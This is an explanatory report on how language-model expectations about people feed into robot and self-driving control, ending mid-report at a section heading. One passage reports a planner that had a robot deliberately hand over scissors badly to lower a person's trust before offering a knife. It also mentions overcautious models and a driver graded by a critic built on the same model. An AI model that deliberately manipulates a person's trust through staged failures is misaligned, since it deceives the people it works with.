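# Safety risks of importing language model priors about people into physical control systems

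## How do expectations learned from text come to steer a robot or a car?

A machine that moves among people has to predict what they will do. A delivery robot in a hospital corridor needs to estimate whether the nurse ahead will step aside, and a car needs to estimate whether the pedestrian at the kerb will cross. The *human model* is the part of a control system that predicts a person's actions, wishes or state of mind. For a long time, engineers wrote human models by hand or fitted them to recordings of people moving. In the 2020s they also began to build them from *language models*, systems trained on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text.

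Language models are attractive for controlling robots and cars because people have written a great deal about how people behave, including what they do after spilling a drink, how close a stranger may stand, and when a pedestrian waits or runs. A model trained on that text can guess how someone will react without any recording of that person or room. But the writers weren't surveying human behaviour, and a bad guess that would only produce an odd sentence in a chat window can make a car brake late.

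In this report, a *prior about people* is what a model expects of a person before or apart from what its sensors show. Every model of human behavior has such a prior, and a good one is useful. For example, a driver who slows outside a school at half past three is rightly acting on a prior. Two kinds of failure recur in the research. A *stereotyped prediction* is a prediction about an individual that changes with a group label irrelevant to the task. A *confabulated prediction* is a plausible statement about a person's presence, action or intention that the sensor data do not support. *Grounding* is the degree to which an output depends on what the sensors recorded.

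### How a prior changes a braking decision

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Two cars approach the same pedestrian, who is standing at the kerb. The first car's model of human behaviour starts with a probability of 0.30 that the pedestrian will cross, and the second car's starts with 0.10. Both cars' cameras then record the pedestrian turning towards the road, a movement that is four times as likely if the pedestrian is about to cross than if they are about to stay put. Each car brakes if its updated probability that the pedestrian will cross exceeds 0.5.

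Bayes' rule gives the new probability. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the strength of the evidence. For the first car, that is 0.30/0.70 × 4 = 1.71, or a probability of 0.63, so it brakes. For the second, it is 0.10/0.90 × 4 = 0.44, or a probability of 0.31, so it does not brake.

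| How much likelier the evidence is if the pedestrian will cross | Car with a prior of 0.30 | Car with a prior of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely (no information) | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 times | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 4 times | 0.63, brakes | 0.31 |
| 10 times | 0.81, brakes | 0.53, brakes |
| 100 times | 0.98, brakes | 0.92, brakes |

A car with prior *p* reaches the threshold when the evidence is (1 − *p*)/*p* times as likely if the pedestrian crosses as if they don't. That ratio is 2.3 for the first car and 9 for the second. Between those values, only the first car brakes, because its prior is higher. Outside them, both cars do the same thing. Priors therefore matter most when evidence is weak, such as at a distance, at night, or when a parked van hides half the pedestrian.

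Evidence usually gets stronger as a car approaches, so the second car may well brake too, but later. At 50 km/h, it travels about 14 metres during each second of delay. Over many encounters, the difference would show up in the *yield rate*, the share of encounters in which a vehicle stops or decides to stop for a pedestrian.

The lower prior may be the right one. If one in ten people standing at that kerb do cross, the first car stops too often, and needless stops have drawbacks of their own. The choice of prior should depend on where the number came from and whether it fits this street and this pedestrian. The braking threshold also matters. A planner that weighs a collision far more heavily than a lost second would brake at a probability well below 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.1 both cars would have stopped.

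### Human models before language models

One long-standing approach treats people as noisily rational. The engineer assigns a value $U(a)$ to each action *a* available to a person and assumes that better actions are more likely, but never certain. Usually, the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{\beta U(a)}$, where β sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the modelled person acts at random, and as β grows the errors disappear. The engineer chooses both the values and β, so the assumptions are explicit and easy to recognise as crude.

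Bayesian theory of mind reverses this reasoning by inferring people's goals and beliefs from their actions. When someone walks towards the kerb and looks left, the model infers which goals and beliefs would make those actions sensible. The probability of a goal given the actions is proportional to the probability of the actions given the goal, times the prior probability of the goal. *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023) describes this family of models as assuming that people behave rationally and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but people do neither consistently.

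The main alternative drops most of the assumptions and trains a neural network on recorded trajectories, the paths that people took. Its prior is whatever was common in the recordings. If the cameras stood at four junctions in one city, its prior reflects how people moved at those junctions. Zhang and Soh object that such methods need large amounts of data on real people, which are difficult and costly to collect.

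With a language model, the source of the prior changes again, this time to text. The model is a probability distribution over sequences of *tokens*, the short pieces of text it reads and writes, and it gives the probability of each possible next token given the earlier ones. When the model continues "The old man at the kerb looked at the traffic and", the probabilities it assigns to "waited" and "stepped" depend on how people have written about old men and traffic. Those two probabilities are a crude human model. They are also *zero-shot*, meaning that the model produces them without training examples from the task.

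A *vision-language model* is a language model that also takes images or video as input. A *vision-language-action model* is a vision-language model trained further to output robot movements or a driving path.

### Five routes from text to motion

The most transparent design replaces the planner's hand-written model of people with a language model and leaves the rest of the planner unchanged. The planner needs the probability of some fact about a person, such as their next action or their trust in the robot, given the present scene and what has happened so far. Zhang and Soh approximate this probability by describing the scene and history in a prompt and using the language model's answer. To get a number, they ask a multiple-choice question with one token per answer and read off the probability of each token. In one prompt, they describe a living room with six people, four of them in a group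 with a radius of 0.92 metres, and ask how socially appropriate it would be for the robot to vacuum in the direction it is facing. A planner can then compare the robot's options by the human reaction each is likely to cause, as Zhang and Soh did for a robot clearing a table and another passing utensils.

An engineer can inspect this prior directly by changing a word in the prompt and seeing how the number changes. The weakness is that all the information must be put into words. Zhang and Soh found that their models did worse on questions involving space and quantities, and that the answers changed with the syntax of the prompt. They suggest using language models to model people at the level of whole tasks and leaving geometry and motion to other models. One of the two models they tested also gave a probability distribution that was too narrow compared with human raters. In the braking example,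 an overconfident prior like this would take stronger evidence to overturn.

A language model can also score the machine's own possible actions. SayCan, a system from Google's robotics researchers, is the best-known case. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave a mobile robot with an arm a fixed repertoire of short skills, each with a description such as "find a sponge". The robot picks its next skill by the rule

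$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; p(\ell_\pi \mid i)\; p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$$

Here $i$ is the user's instruction, $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill π, $s$ is the current state of the world and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill succeeds. The first factor is the language model's probability that the skill is a sensible next step for the instruction. The second is the probability that the robot can carry out the skill from the current state. Ahn and colleagues trained the second factor by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 when human raters judged from video that the skill had succeeded and 0 otherwise. Multiplying the two factors assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. After each skill, the system adds the skill's description to the prompt and scores every skill again, until "done" scores highest.

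The second factor grounds the choice in what the robot can do. In an empty corridor, "pick up the apple" scores low however well it suits the request. On 101 tasks in a real kitchen, the robot performed nearly twice as well with this grounding as without it. But the grounding doesn't check the language model's prediction of what the person wants. For the request "I spilled my drink, can you help?", suppose, again for illustration, that the robot has a 0.8 probability of successfully fetching either a sponge or a fresh can. If the language model gives the sponge 0.5 and the can 0.3, the products are 0.40 and 0.24. Because the 0.8 is the same for both, the language model's prediction of what people want after a spill determines the choice. Ahn and colleagues expected their method to inherit the language model's biases, which makes sense because no term in the rule measures what this particular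 person wants.

In a looser arrangement, an image-captioning model writes a sentence or two about the scene, and a language model then chooses what to do from that text alone. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (Azeem, Hundt and colleagues, 2024) surveys how roboticists use language models, and several of the systems it covers work from text of this kind. One of them checks whether a robot has finished a subtask by giving a language model written descriptions of the task, the plan and the state so far. Such designs are easy to build because both parts come ready-made, but they lose whatever the caption omits, which can easily include the direction of someone's gaze or the half-step they take before crossing. A caption can also include too much. Where an ordinary pedestrian detector reports a box, a position and a speed, a caption may mention "an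 elderly woman" or "a homeless man", and the language model then responds to everything its training text associates with those words.

Vision-language-action models do not need the intermediate sentence. Training starts with a vision-language model that has already learned from internet text and images, and continues on demonstrations of robots or cars in action. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) calls the starting model a "general-purpose prior" for learned decision making and counts its inherited knowledge as a strength, especially in rare situations with few demonstrations. For example, if a fallen tree blocks the lane and no demonstration covers that situation, common sense from pretraining suggests using the clear lane alongside. The model also inherits expectations about people, and these too are likely to have the most influence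 where demonstrations are fewest. As in the braking example, the prior matters more when the evidence is weak, but here the weak evidence is in the training data.

In these models the expectation is spread over billions of parameters and mixed with whatever the demonstrations taught, so nobody can point to a single number for it, such as 0.30 or 0.10. Some of the models write out their reasoning before they act. In the driving setup that Foutter and colleagues use, the model writes a scene description, a justification and a manoeuvre such as "yield", then plans a path. This text may not be a reliable guide to the prior. Foutter and colleagues compared two training stages of Nvidia's Alpamayo driving models on 200 recorded scenes and found that further training often improved the path even when the written reasoning stayed the same or got worse. A more direct check is the *counterfactual pair*,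 two test cases that are identical except for one feature. For example, if a car was changing lanes because of a fallen tree, it should drive straight on when the tree is deleted from the image.

The last route leaves no language model in the machine. A large model labels or scores training data, and engineers train a smaller, faster model on the result. Waymo, the robotaxi company, describes this practice in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Its "teacher" models are too big to run in a car, so it distils them into "student" models, which learn to reproduce what the teachers do. Azeem and colleagues list related uses in robotics, in which a language model writes the reward function that a robot trains on, or generates the simulated environment and the expert demonstrations. In each case, an expectation about people can pass from text into a network that doesn't process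 text, and an auditor who looks only for language models on board will miss it.

### What is in use in late 2026

Waymo has the largest documented deployment. Its cars had driven more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), and a vision-language model contributes to the driving. The company trained that model using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, and adapted it to driving data. A separate module combines camera, lidar and radar signals for fast reactions. Both feed a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates paths for the car, so expectations learned from text can influence predictions about pedestrians. The size of that influence is unclear because Waymo gives no figure in either post.

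Waymo describes the vision-language model's contribution as high-level "hints". In one of its examples, a police officer is directing traffic by hand at a collision, and the car has to work out what the officer intends. This requires modelling a person, in a situation uncommon enough that driving logs alone may not cover it. Waymo states that vision-language models cannot steer a car by themselves, because they respond too slowly and judge space too poorly. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the company's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov explained the fast module using the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". A prior has the most influence at moments like this, and Waymo assigns them to the part of the system that relies on sensors.

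Both modules have a *safety layer* behind them, a separate controller that can slow or stop the machine whatever the learned model proposes. Waymo's version checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and can reject one that risks a collision. But estimating the risk of hitting a pedestrian requires assuming where the pedestrian will be in two seconds, so the safety layer also needs a model of human behavior, though a simpler one.

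Waymo trains and tests its driver largely in *closed-loop simulation*, in which the machine's actions change what happens next, including what simulated people do. The driver, the simulator and the automated critic that grades the driving all derive from one foundation model. If that model had learned a mistaken expectation about pedestrians, the simulated pedestrians might behave as it predicts and the critic might fail to flag the error. Waymo warns that a driver without a strong critic risks "grading its own homework", but this danger is harder to rule out when all three derive from the same model.

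Other companies rely more heavily on learned models. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing end-to-end networks, which turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands, and say these are capable of humanlike reasoning, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). Waymo told Axios that it had tried pure versions of this approach and that they did not meet its safety standard at the scale it operates, though this claim deserves some discount because Waymo is a direct competitor. An end-to-end network also need not contain a language model, so the term doesn't show whether text has shaped a system's expectations. Understanding AI compared the companies' own descriptions of their systems and judged the systems more alike than the public argument suggests.

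Some prominent driving models are research systems. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* describes EMMA, which Waymo's researchers built on Gemini. EMMA takes camera images and a text description of the route command and the car's recent motion, and outputs the points the car should pass through next. Foutter and colleagues tested Alpamayo on driving benchmarks and edited images, without a car on a road.

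Robots are at an earlier stage. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 family in July 2026. The company opened the reasoning model to the public and kept the vision-language-action models for early-access partners. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a more capable vision-language-action model, again for partners. Humanoid robots running Google DeepMind's models picked metal brackets from bins on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany with 96% success. One model tracked the overall job while the other moved the arms and hands. The Chinese news site ifeng noted in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026) that this was a proof of concept and that the company had not disclosed the number of trials.

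General-purpose language models have become competitive as robot controllers without being adapted for robotics. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave several of them control of a simulated humanoid for ten household and light industrial tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. It had a perfect record on the toy piano task, but no model got a full load of laundry into the washing machine. Language models hold the top two places in the ranking that accompanies Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every architecture designed for robot control. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes an OpenAI employee who connected GPT-6 Astra to an inexpensive physical arm and had it paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Performance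 depends heavily on how engineers connect the model to the robot. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves and did far better when they supervised a controller trained for the purpose.

These results come from tasks with pianos, brackets, laundry and paint. They show that a language model can now move a robot competently, which was in doubt until recently. But the model's expectations about people remain almost untested, because hardly any of the tasks involve a person.

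## Do robots anticipate people better with a language model?

The tests that do involve people are smaller, and the first was by Zhang and Soh in 2023. They found that language models were about as good as purpose-built models of people at social judgement, but poor at anything that depended on distance. Most robots built since then use the language model to judge the situation and other software to handle positions and speeds.

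### The first test

In symbols, Zhang and Soh replace the real probability of a person's state $z$, such as trusting the robot, with the language model's probability $p_l$ of that answer. Here $s$ is the scene, $h$ is the history, and $f$ turns both into the prompt $x$:

$$p(z \mid s, h) \approx p_l(z \mid x), \qquad x = f(s, h)$$

Zhang and Soh tested OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and the smaller, openly available FLAN-T5-XXL, both now long out of date, on three datasets. The MANNERS-DB test set has 800 simulated household scenes, each with a robot action that 15 people rated from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate). Trust-Transfer has 189 records of how much people trusted a robot before and after watching it attempt two tasks. SocialIQA has 1,954 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as why Tracy pressed up against Austin in a small elevator. On each dataset,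 Zhang and Soh compared the language models with a published model trained on examples from that dataset.

| Dataset | Error measure (lower is better) | text-davinci-003 | FLAN-T5-XXL | Purpose-built model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANNERS-DB | Root mean square error | 0.737 | 0.739 | 0.764 |
| Trust-Transfer | Mean absolute error | 0.158 | 0.211 | 0.159 |
| SocialIQA | Share of wrong answers | 0.278 | 0.181 | 0.340 |

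A near tie is a good result for models that were given no training examples from the task. It should count for somewhat less because the raw datasets were public and may have been in the language models' training data. Beating the purpose-built model for SocialIQA also means less, because that model was itself a small, older language model.

Agreement varied widely by action. On MANNERS-DB, text-davinci-003 agreed with the majority of raters on whether an action was acceptable in 96% of cases when the robot was carrying small objects, but in only 56% when it was vacuuming and 52% when it was mopping, the two actions that intrude most on people's space. All of the mopping errors were cases where the model accepted an action that most raters rejected, and these made up more than half of the mopping cases it accepted.

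Zhang and Soh found that the robot clearly invaded someone's space in 56 of the 89 vacuuming and mopping failures, for instance because a person was standing in the area it was about to clean. When asked directly whether the working area intruded on anybody's personal space, both models wrongly answered no in all 56 cases. Prompting text-davinci-003 to reason step by step corrected 15 of its answers. In one of the remaining failures, the prompt stated that the closest person was 0.53 metres away and that the working area was 2.00 metres. The model repeated both numbers correctly but still answered that there was no intrusion, so the error was not due to missing information.

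A human model should also capture how much people disagree. Zhang and Soh measured this with entropy, which is higher the more evenly a distribution spreads over the possible answers. They divided the entropy of the model's answers, $q$, by that of the human ratings, $p$:

$$S(q,p) = \frac{\sum_z q(z)\log q(z)}{\sum_z p(z)\log p(z)}$$

A value of 1 means that the model's predictions are as spread out as people's ratings, and a value below 1 means that the model underestimates how much people disagree. Suppose 10% of people rate an action 1, 20% rate it 2, 40% rate it 3, 20% rate it 4 and 10% rate it 5. A model that puts 80% on 3 and 10% on each neighbour matches the average rating but has an $S$ of 0.43. A robot using that model would expect one bystander in ten to find the action inappropriate, when three in ten would. The scores for text-davinci-003 were close to this, at 0.47 for actions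 in a circle around the robot and 0.59 for actions in one direction. FLAN-T5-XXL overestimated the disagreement, with scores of 1.35 and 1.23.

### Planning around a person's trust

Predicting ratings is easier than choosing actions based on them, so Zhang and Soh also put the language model inside a planner, which they tested first in simulation and then with people. In 10,000 simulated runs of a table-clearing game, the best version earned an average of 6.17 points, the same as a planner using a model of people that researchers had designed for that game.

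In the new experiment, a robot arm passes four dirty utensils to someone at a sink: a spatula, an egg whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife. Each turn, the person either lets the robot pass the item or fetches it. A good handover earns 1 point, a handover that leaves the person only the dirty end to hold loses 1, and fetching the item earns nothing. The robot always drops the knife, which loses 10 points, and the participants don't know this. The robot therefore does best if people trust it with everything except the knife.

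The planner with the language model brought that about by having the robot deliberately present the scissors by the wrong end if the person accepted the spatula and the whisk. This was meant to lower the person's trust before the robot offered the knife. The deliberate failure loses 2 points compared with a good handover, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of the person accepting the knife by more than 20 percentage points. The effect was much larger, with 18 of the 20 participants who saw the deliberate failure fetching the knife themselves, compared with 1 of the 15 who saw the robot hand over the scissors properly.

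Nine of 32 people (28.1%) let the robot pass the knife under the language-model plan, compared with 21 of 33 (63.6%) under a basic plan that passed the four items in order and ignored trust. The average score was −1.88 with the language-model plan and −4.24 with the basic plan, a difference that just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042).

For safety, the 65 participants chose their actions in a video survey, so nobody reached towards a robot holding a knife. The basic plan was also easy to beat. A fixed rule to fumble the scissors might have done as well as the language model, so the experiment is better evidence for modelling trust than for using a language model to do it.

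Five participants in the language-model group fetched the whisk themselves on the second turn. The model predicted that they would not trust the robot with the knife either, so the robot offered it next, and all five accepted. They explained that the knife's handle resembled the spatula's, while the whisk's shorter handle looked harder for the robot to manage. The human model, which did not account for handle shape, had treated their doubt about the whisk as doubt about the robot. This mistake accounts for five of the nine people who accepted the knife.

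### Agreement with human judgements of robots

A year later, Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues reran three earlier user studies with language models in place of the participants, in *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human–Robot Interactions?* (2024). They measured agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 when the model and people rank the cases in the same order. GPT-4 reached 0.82 on what a robot should say or do after events such as knocking a box off a table, and 0.83 on how desirable, intentional and surprising various behaviours were. GPT-3.5, the next best, scored 0.54 and 0.66.

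GPT-4 rated everything too high, an error that rank correlation does not detect. On a five-point scale, it rated the robot's statements about what was happening or what the robot would do next 1.8 points higher than people did. A robot that spoke whenever the predicted rating passed 3 would speak in many situations where people would prefer it to stay quiet. GPT-4 also rated the robots' behaviour as more desirable than people did. Errors in the mopping cases went in the same direction, with the model approving of things that bystanders would not.

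In the third study, people had judged certain behaviours differently depending on whether a human or a robot performed them. GPT-4 mostly gave both the same score. The differences between its human and robot scores correlated weakly with the differences in people's scores for desirability (0.20) and surprise (0.03), but more strongly for intentionality (0.64). A likely explanation is that most text about behaviour is about humans, so the model has learned little about how people react when a machine does the same thing, though Wachowiak and colleagues did not test this.

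Step-by-step reasoning lowered the correlations in all three studies. Replacing the written descriptions with frames and dialogue from the original videos caused a larger drop. GPT-4 with vision described only half of the videos correctly, and its correlation with people's preferences fell from 0.82 to 0.57. In one video that it misread, a robot drove so close to people that they had to step out of its way.

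### Moving through crowds

Robots get their information from cameras, so that drop matters more for them than the high scores on text. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models on 60 scenes that robots had recorded on a university campus. The models answered 4,968 questions about where pedestrians were, how they were moving and whether they were responding to the robot. At least five people answered the same questions for each scene, and a model's score is the average share of them who agreed with its answer. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 0.62, slightly above the average individual at 0.60. Hand-written rules that used the pedestrians' tracked positions scored 0.64. The maximum possible score was 0.74, for always giving the most common human answer. The rules scored higher even on the social questions, by 0.71 to 0.66. Newer models would probably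 do better, but a robot that already tracks the people around it can answer many of these questions without one.

Vision-language models can help more where position alone is misleading. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested a four-legged robot in four such scenes: a worker on a ladder, two people talking as they walk, someone taking a photograph, and a queue at a vending machine. A planner that only avoids obstacles may send the robot between a photographer and the subject because there is room to pass. In their system, conventional software finds three to six collision-free paths and draws them on the camera image, and a vision-language model picks the most considerate one. Over three trials per scene, the robot never entered the spaces that Fang and colleagues had marked as off limits, such as the area around the ladder. It also reached its goal faster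 than the five alternatives in at least the ladder and conversation scenes.

A separate network, trained on human trajectories, predicted where people would walk over the next 2.4 seconds. Without its predictions, the share of candidate paths that cut through a group rose from 9% to 39%. Most of the anticipation, in the narrow sense of predicting where people will walk, therefore came from this network, while the language model supplied knowledge of etiquette.

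Liao, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *G2-Nav*, gave the model a different job. Their robot plans over a map in which every location has a cost, and the part of the cost at location $m$ that comes from people and other moving or notable objects is

$$K(m) = \sum_i s_i\, G(m;\, r_i, v_i)$$

Each person *i* adds a bell-shaped hill $G$ to the map, centred on their position $r_i$ and stretched according to their velocity $v_i$, both of which come from the sensors. The vision-language model supplies only the score $s_i$, which ranges from 1 for someone worth monitoring to 5 for an immediate danger, or is −1 for someone the robot could follow because they are heading the same way. The model's prior about people therefore enters the plan as one bounded number per person, which an engineer can read.

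This system and five others each ran six times along a crowded 150-metre campus corridor next to a car park, with a supervisor ready to stop the robot.

| Method | Stops to prevent a collision | Stops at the car park boundary | Average seconds within 0.3 m of an obstacle | Average seconds to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost map with vision-language scores (G2-Nav) | 0 | 0 | 6.9 | 278 |
| Path choice by vision-language model (Fang and colleagues) | 10 | 11 | 10.2 | 518 |
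| Plain obstacle avoidance | 2 | 0 | 11.9 | 392 |
| Hand-written repulsion from people | 3 | 13 | 4.4 | 352 |
| Following people ahead | 6 | 7 | 8.1 | 322 |
| Network trained on videos from the web | 15 | 9 | 16.6 | 403 |

The path-choosing method that performed best in Fang and colleagues' staged scenes needed 21 stops in Liao and colleagues' test, while plain obstacle avoidance, which doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles, needed two. Part of the reason is that Liao and colleagues replaced the smaller model that Fang and colleagues had trained for the job with their own general-purpose model, which took about four seconds to respond. By then, the crowd had moved. Each team also found its own system best, in a test it had designed, over a handful of runs.

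A comparison within G2-Nav isolates the language model's contribution better. On 83 recorded drives, the robot's planned path differed from the human operator's by an average of 0.55 metres when the model scored how much each person and object mattered, and by 1.12 metres when they all got the same default score. The model's scores therefore brought the robot closer to what a considerate human driver did.

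Vision-language-action models output the movement directly, so they provide no such number to inspect. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested one of these models, OmniVLA, by comparing recorded scenes of pedestrians with counterfactual versions that had bins, bollards or other objects in the same places. The robot's planned path gave people an average of 2 millimetres more room than objects. Its detour was wider when a pedestrian stood out more from the background. Yet a simple classifier could use the model's internal activations to tell people from objects, and could predict an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy. The activations therefore contained the relevant information, but training by imitation had not taught the model to act on it.

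Wang and colleagues retrained the model in two stages. The first, training on the counterfactual pairs, raised the share it handled correctly from 53% to 96%, but near-collisions rose slightly, from 2,460 to 2,580 of 4,902 frames. They fell to 334 only after the second stage, which taught the model to slow or stop when the recording showed an obstacle coming too close within the next second. Recognising people therefore did not by itself make the robot safer. Even the final model, which handled 93% of pairs correctly, gave people only 4.5 centimetres more room than objects. In five physical trials with a pedestrian, the original model collided once and reached its goal once, while the retrained model reached the goal every time without a collision.

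### Handing things over

Handing someone a tool requires a guess about how they will hold it. *LLM-Handover* (Tulbure, Zurbrügg and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a robot arm in which the user states the task, such as driving a screw, and a language model infers which part of the tool the person will grip so that the robot can hold another. With correct information about the object's parts, the language model chose a suitable grip for the robot in 98% of cases when it also had information about where the person would hold the object, and in 80% when it did not.

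Tulbure and colleagues report that 83% of 75 physical handovers succeeded, though their figures for the separate categories imply a rate closer to 80%. In a study with 14 people, 12 preferred the system to an earlier one that did not model the person's task. Participants had to adjust their grip after 14% of handovers, compared with 36% with the earlier system.

The errors clustered where a person's plan was unusual. Success fell to 60% for unconventional uses and to 40% for opening a jar with a spoon. For hammering with a screwdriver, GPT-4o correctly predicted which part the person would hold in only 1 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's later o1-preview got all 10 right on that task but only 2 of 10 on the spoon task, so a stronger model can correct some of these errors.

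### What has changed since 2023

Models still have trouble with space, but they can now err on the side of too much caution. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) describes models that treat any nearby person as a collision risk, even one who is standing still or outside the robot's path. They neglect which way the person is moving and whether the robot is approaching. The models in 2023 made the opposite mistake when they approved of a robot mopping where someone stood. Both mistakes come from failing to relate a person's position to the robot's body, but a test that counts only missed dangers would score the newer one as an improvement. Similarly, Liao and colleagues' model sometimes gave every object the same score, which made the robot too timid.

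One response is to measure the distances and put them in the prompt. The laboratory robot in *Human-Aware Robot Behaviour in Self-Driving Labs* (2026) does this before asking a model whether a chemist is blocking the way or busy at a fume cupboard. This only helps if the model uses the numbers properly, as the 0.53 metres in Zhang and Soh showed. *Narrate2Nav* (Payandeh, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2025) still lists weak sensitivity to continuous quantities among the obstacles to precise control.

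Delay mattered little for a planner that worked out its moves in advance, but it may be the harder limit on a moving robot. In *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), Cai, Yamasaki and Xiao put the response time of vision-language models at hundreds of milliseconds to several seconds, but a robot among people needs to update its motion about ten times a second. The handover system needed 3 to 25 seconds of computing and ignored the movement of the person's hand, which participants found unnatural.

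Cai and colleagues therefore recommend that the model set goals, costs and constraints, and that a fast controller drive the robot using the model's latest advice. G2-Nav works this way. If the robot is moving at its top speed of 1 metre per second and a pedestrian is walking towards it at 1.4 metres per second, the gap between them shrinks by 9.6 metres during a four-second query. In the meantime, a safety layer checks the laser scan for anything unrecognised in the robot's path over the next 1.5 seconds. It intervened about 20 times an hour in the corridor.

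## Do vehicles anticipate pedestrians better with a language model?

Cars face the same prediction problem as corridor robots, but at ten or more times the speed. On the standard test for this problem, general-purpose vision-language models do about as well as older specialised predictors on some datasets and clearly worse on another. The driving models built on them do worse than you would expect from those scores, and several recognise a pedestrian in the car's path but still plan to drive on.

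### The crossing task

In the *crossing task*, a model receives about half a second of video (16 frames) from a car's front camera and predicts whether a given pedestrian will cross in front of the car one to two seconds later. According to *Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024), researchers mostly use two datasets. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) has 346 short clips from several places in North America and Europe. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation) has more than six hours of video and a record of the car's speed, but *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) notes that all the video was filmed in Toronto in clear weather.

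Accuracy, the share of correct answers, overstates a model's skill when one outcome is common. *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (2022) reports that 512 of the 1,842 pedestrians in the PIE dataset cross. A program that always answers "won't cross" is right 72% of the time, even though it misses everyone who crosses. In the part of the JAAD dataset with behaviour labels, 402 of 648 people cross, so always answering "will cross" is right 62% of the time.

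Two other helpful measures are F1 and the area under the curve (AUC). F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of predicted crossers who do cross and recall $R$ is the share of actual crossers the model identifies. F1 can mislead too, since always answering "will cross" on that part of JAAD scores 0.77. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen crosser higher than a randomly chosen non-crosser. A constant answer gets 0.5 however common crossing is, which makes AUC the safest of the three for comparing models.

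### General-purpose models on the task

*Seeing Beyond Frames* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro zero-shot on short JAAD clips. Each clip had a box drawn round the pedestrian and came with a note on whether the car was speeding up, slowing down or holding its speed. The prompt asked whether the pedestrian would be "crossing" or "not-crossing" one second later. The paper compared Gemini's answers with published scores for nine specialised models from 2018 to 2022.

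In *Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models*, Azarmi, Rezaei and Wang (2025) focused mainly on how to word the prompt. They wrote 13 versions of each part, had ChatGPT rewrite them over 40 rounds, and kept the versions that did best on 365 labelled cases, so the test was not strictly zero-shot. OpenAI's GPT-4V performed best of the four models they tried. They also used FU-PIP, a smaller dataset of busy junctions.

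| Dataset | Model | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| JAAD | GPT-4V, optimised prompt | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| JAAD | Specialised (Pedestrian Graph+) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| JAAD | Always "will cross" | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| PIE | GPT-4V, optimised prompt | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| PIE | Specialised (PIP-Net) | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| PIE | Always "won't cross" | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0 |
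| FU-PIP | GPT-4V, optimised prompt | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| FU-PIP | Specialised (PIP-Net) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

In Azarmi and colleagues' results, conventional models have a higher AUC than vision-language models on all three datasets, with a wide gap on PIE. Azarmi and colleagues nevertheless conclude that vision-language models outperform conventional ones.

The JAAD scores also don't seem to come from the same test. Every wrong answer is either a missed crosser or a false alarm, so accuracy $A$, precision and recall together determine the share of crossers among the test cases:

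$$\pi = \frac{1-A}{1-2R+R/P}$$

The implied share of people who crossed is about 80% for Gemini, which had a precision of 0.96 and a recall of 0.69, about 40% for GPT-4V, and 62% to 67% for the specialised models. Unless the papers averaged their measures in different ways, they tested on different mixes of people. If 80% of the people in Gemini's test did cross, always answering "will cross" would have beaten it, with an accuracy of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89.

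Gemini's higher AUC is the only part of its lead that this problem doesn't affect, and the models it beat are at least three years older. Recall matters more for safety. One second before pedestrians crossed, Gemini failed to predict about 30% of the crossings. One of the specialised models missed only 7%, but it raised more false alarms.

### The car's speed as a clue

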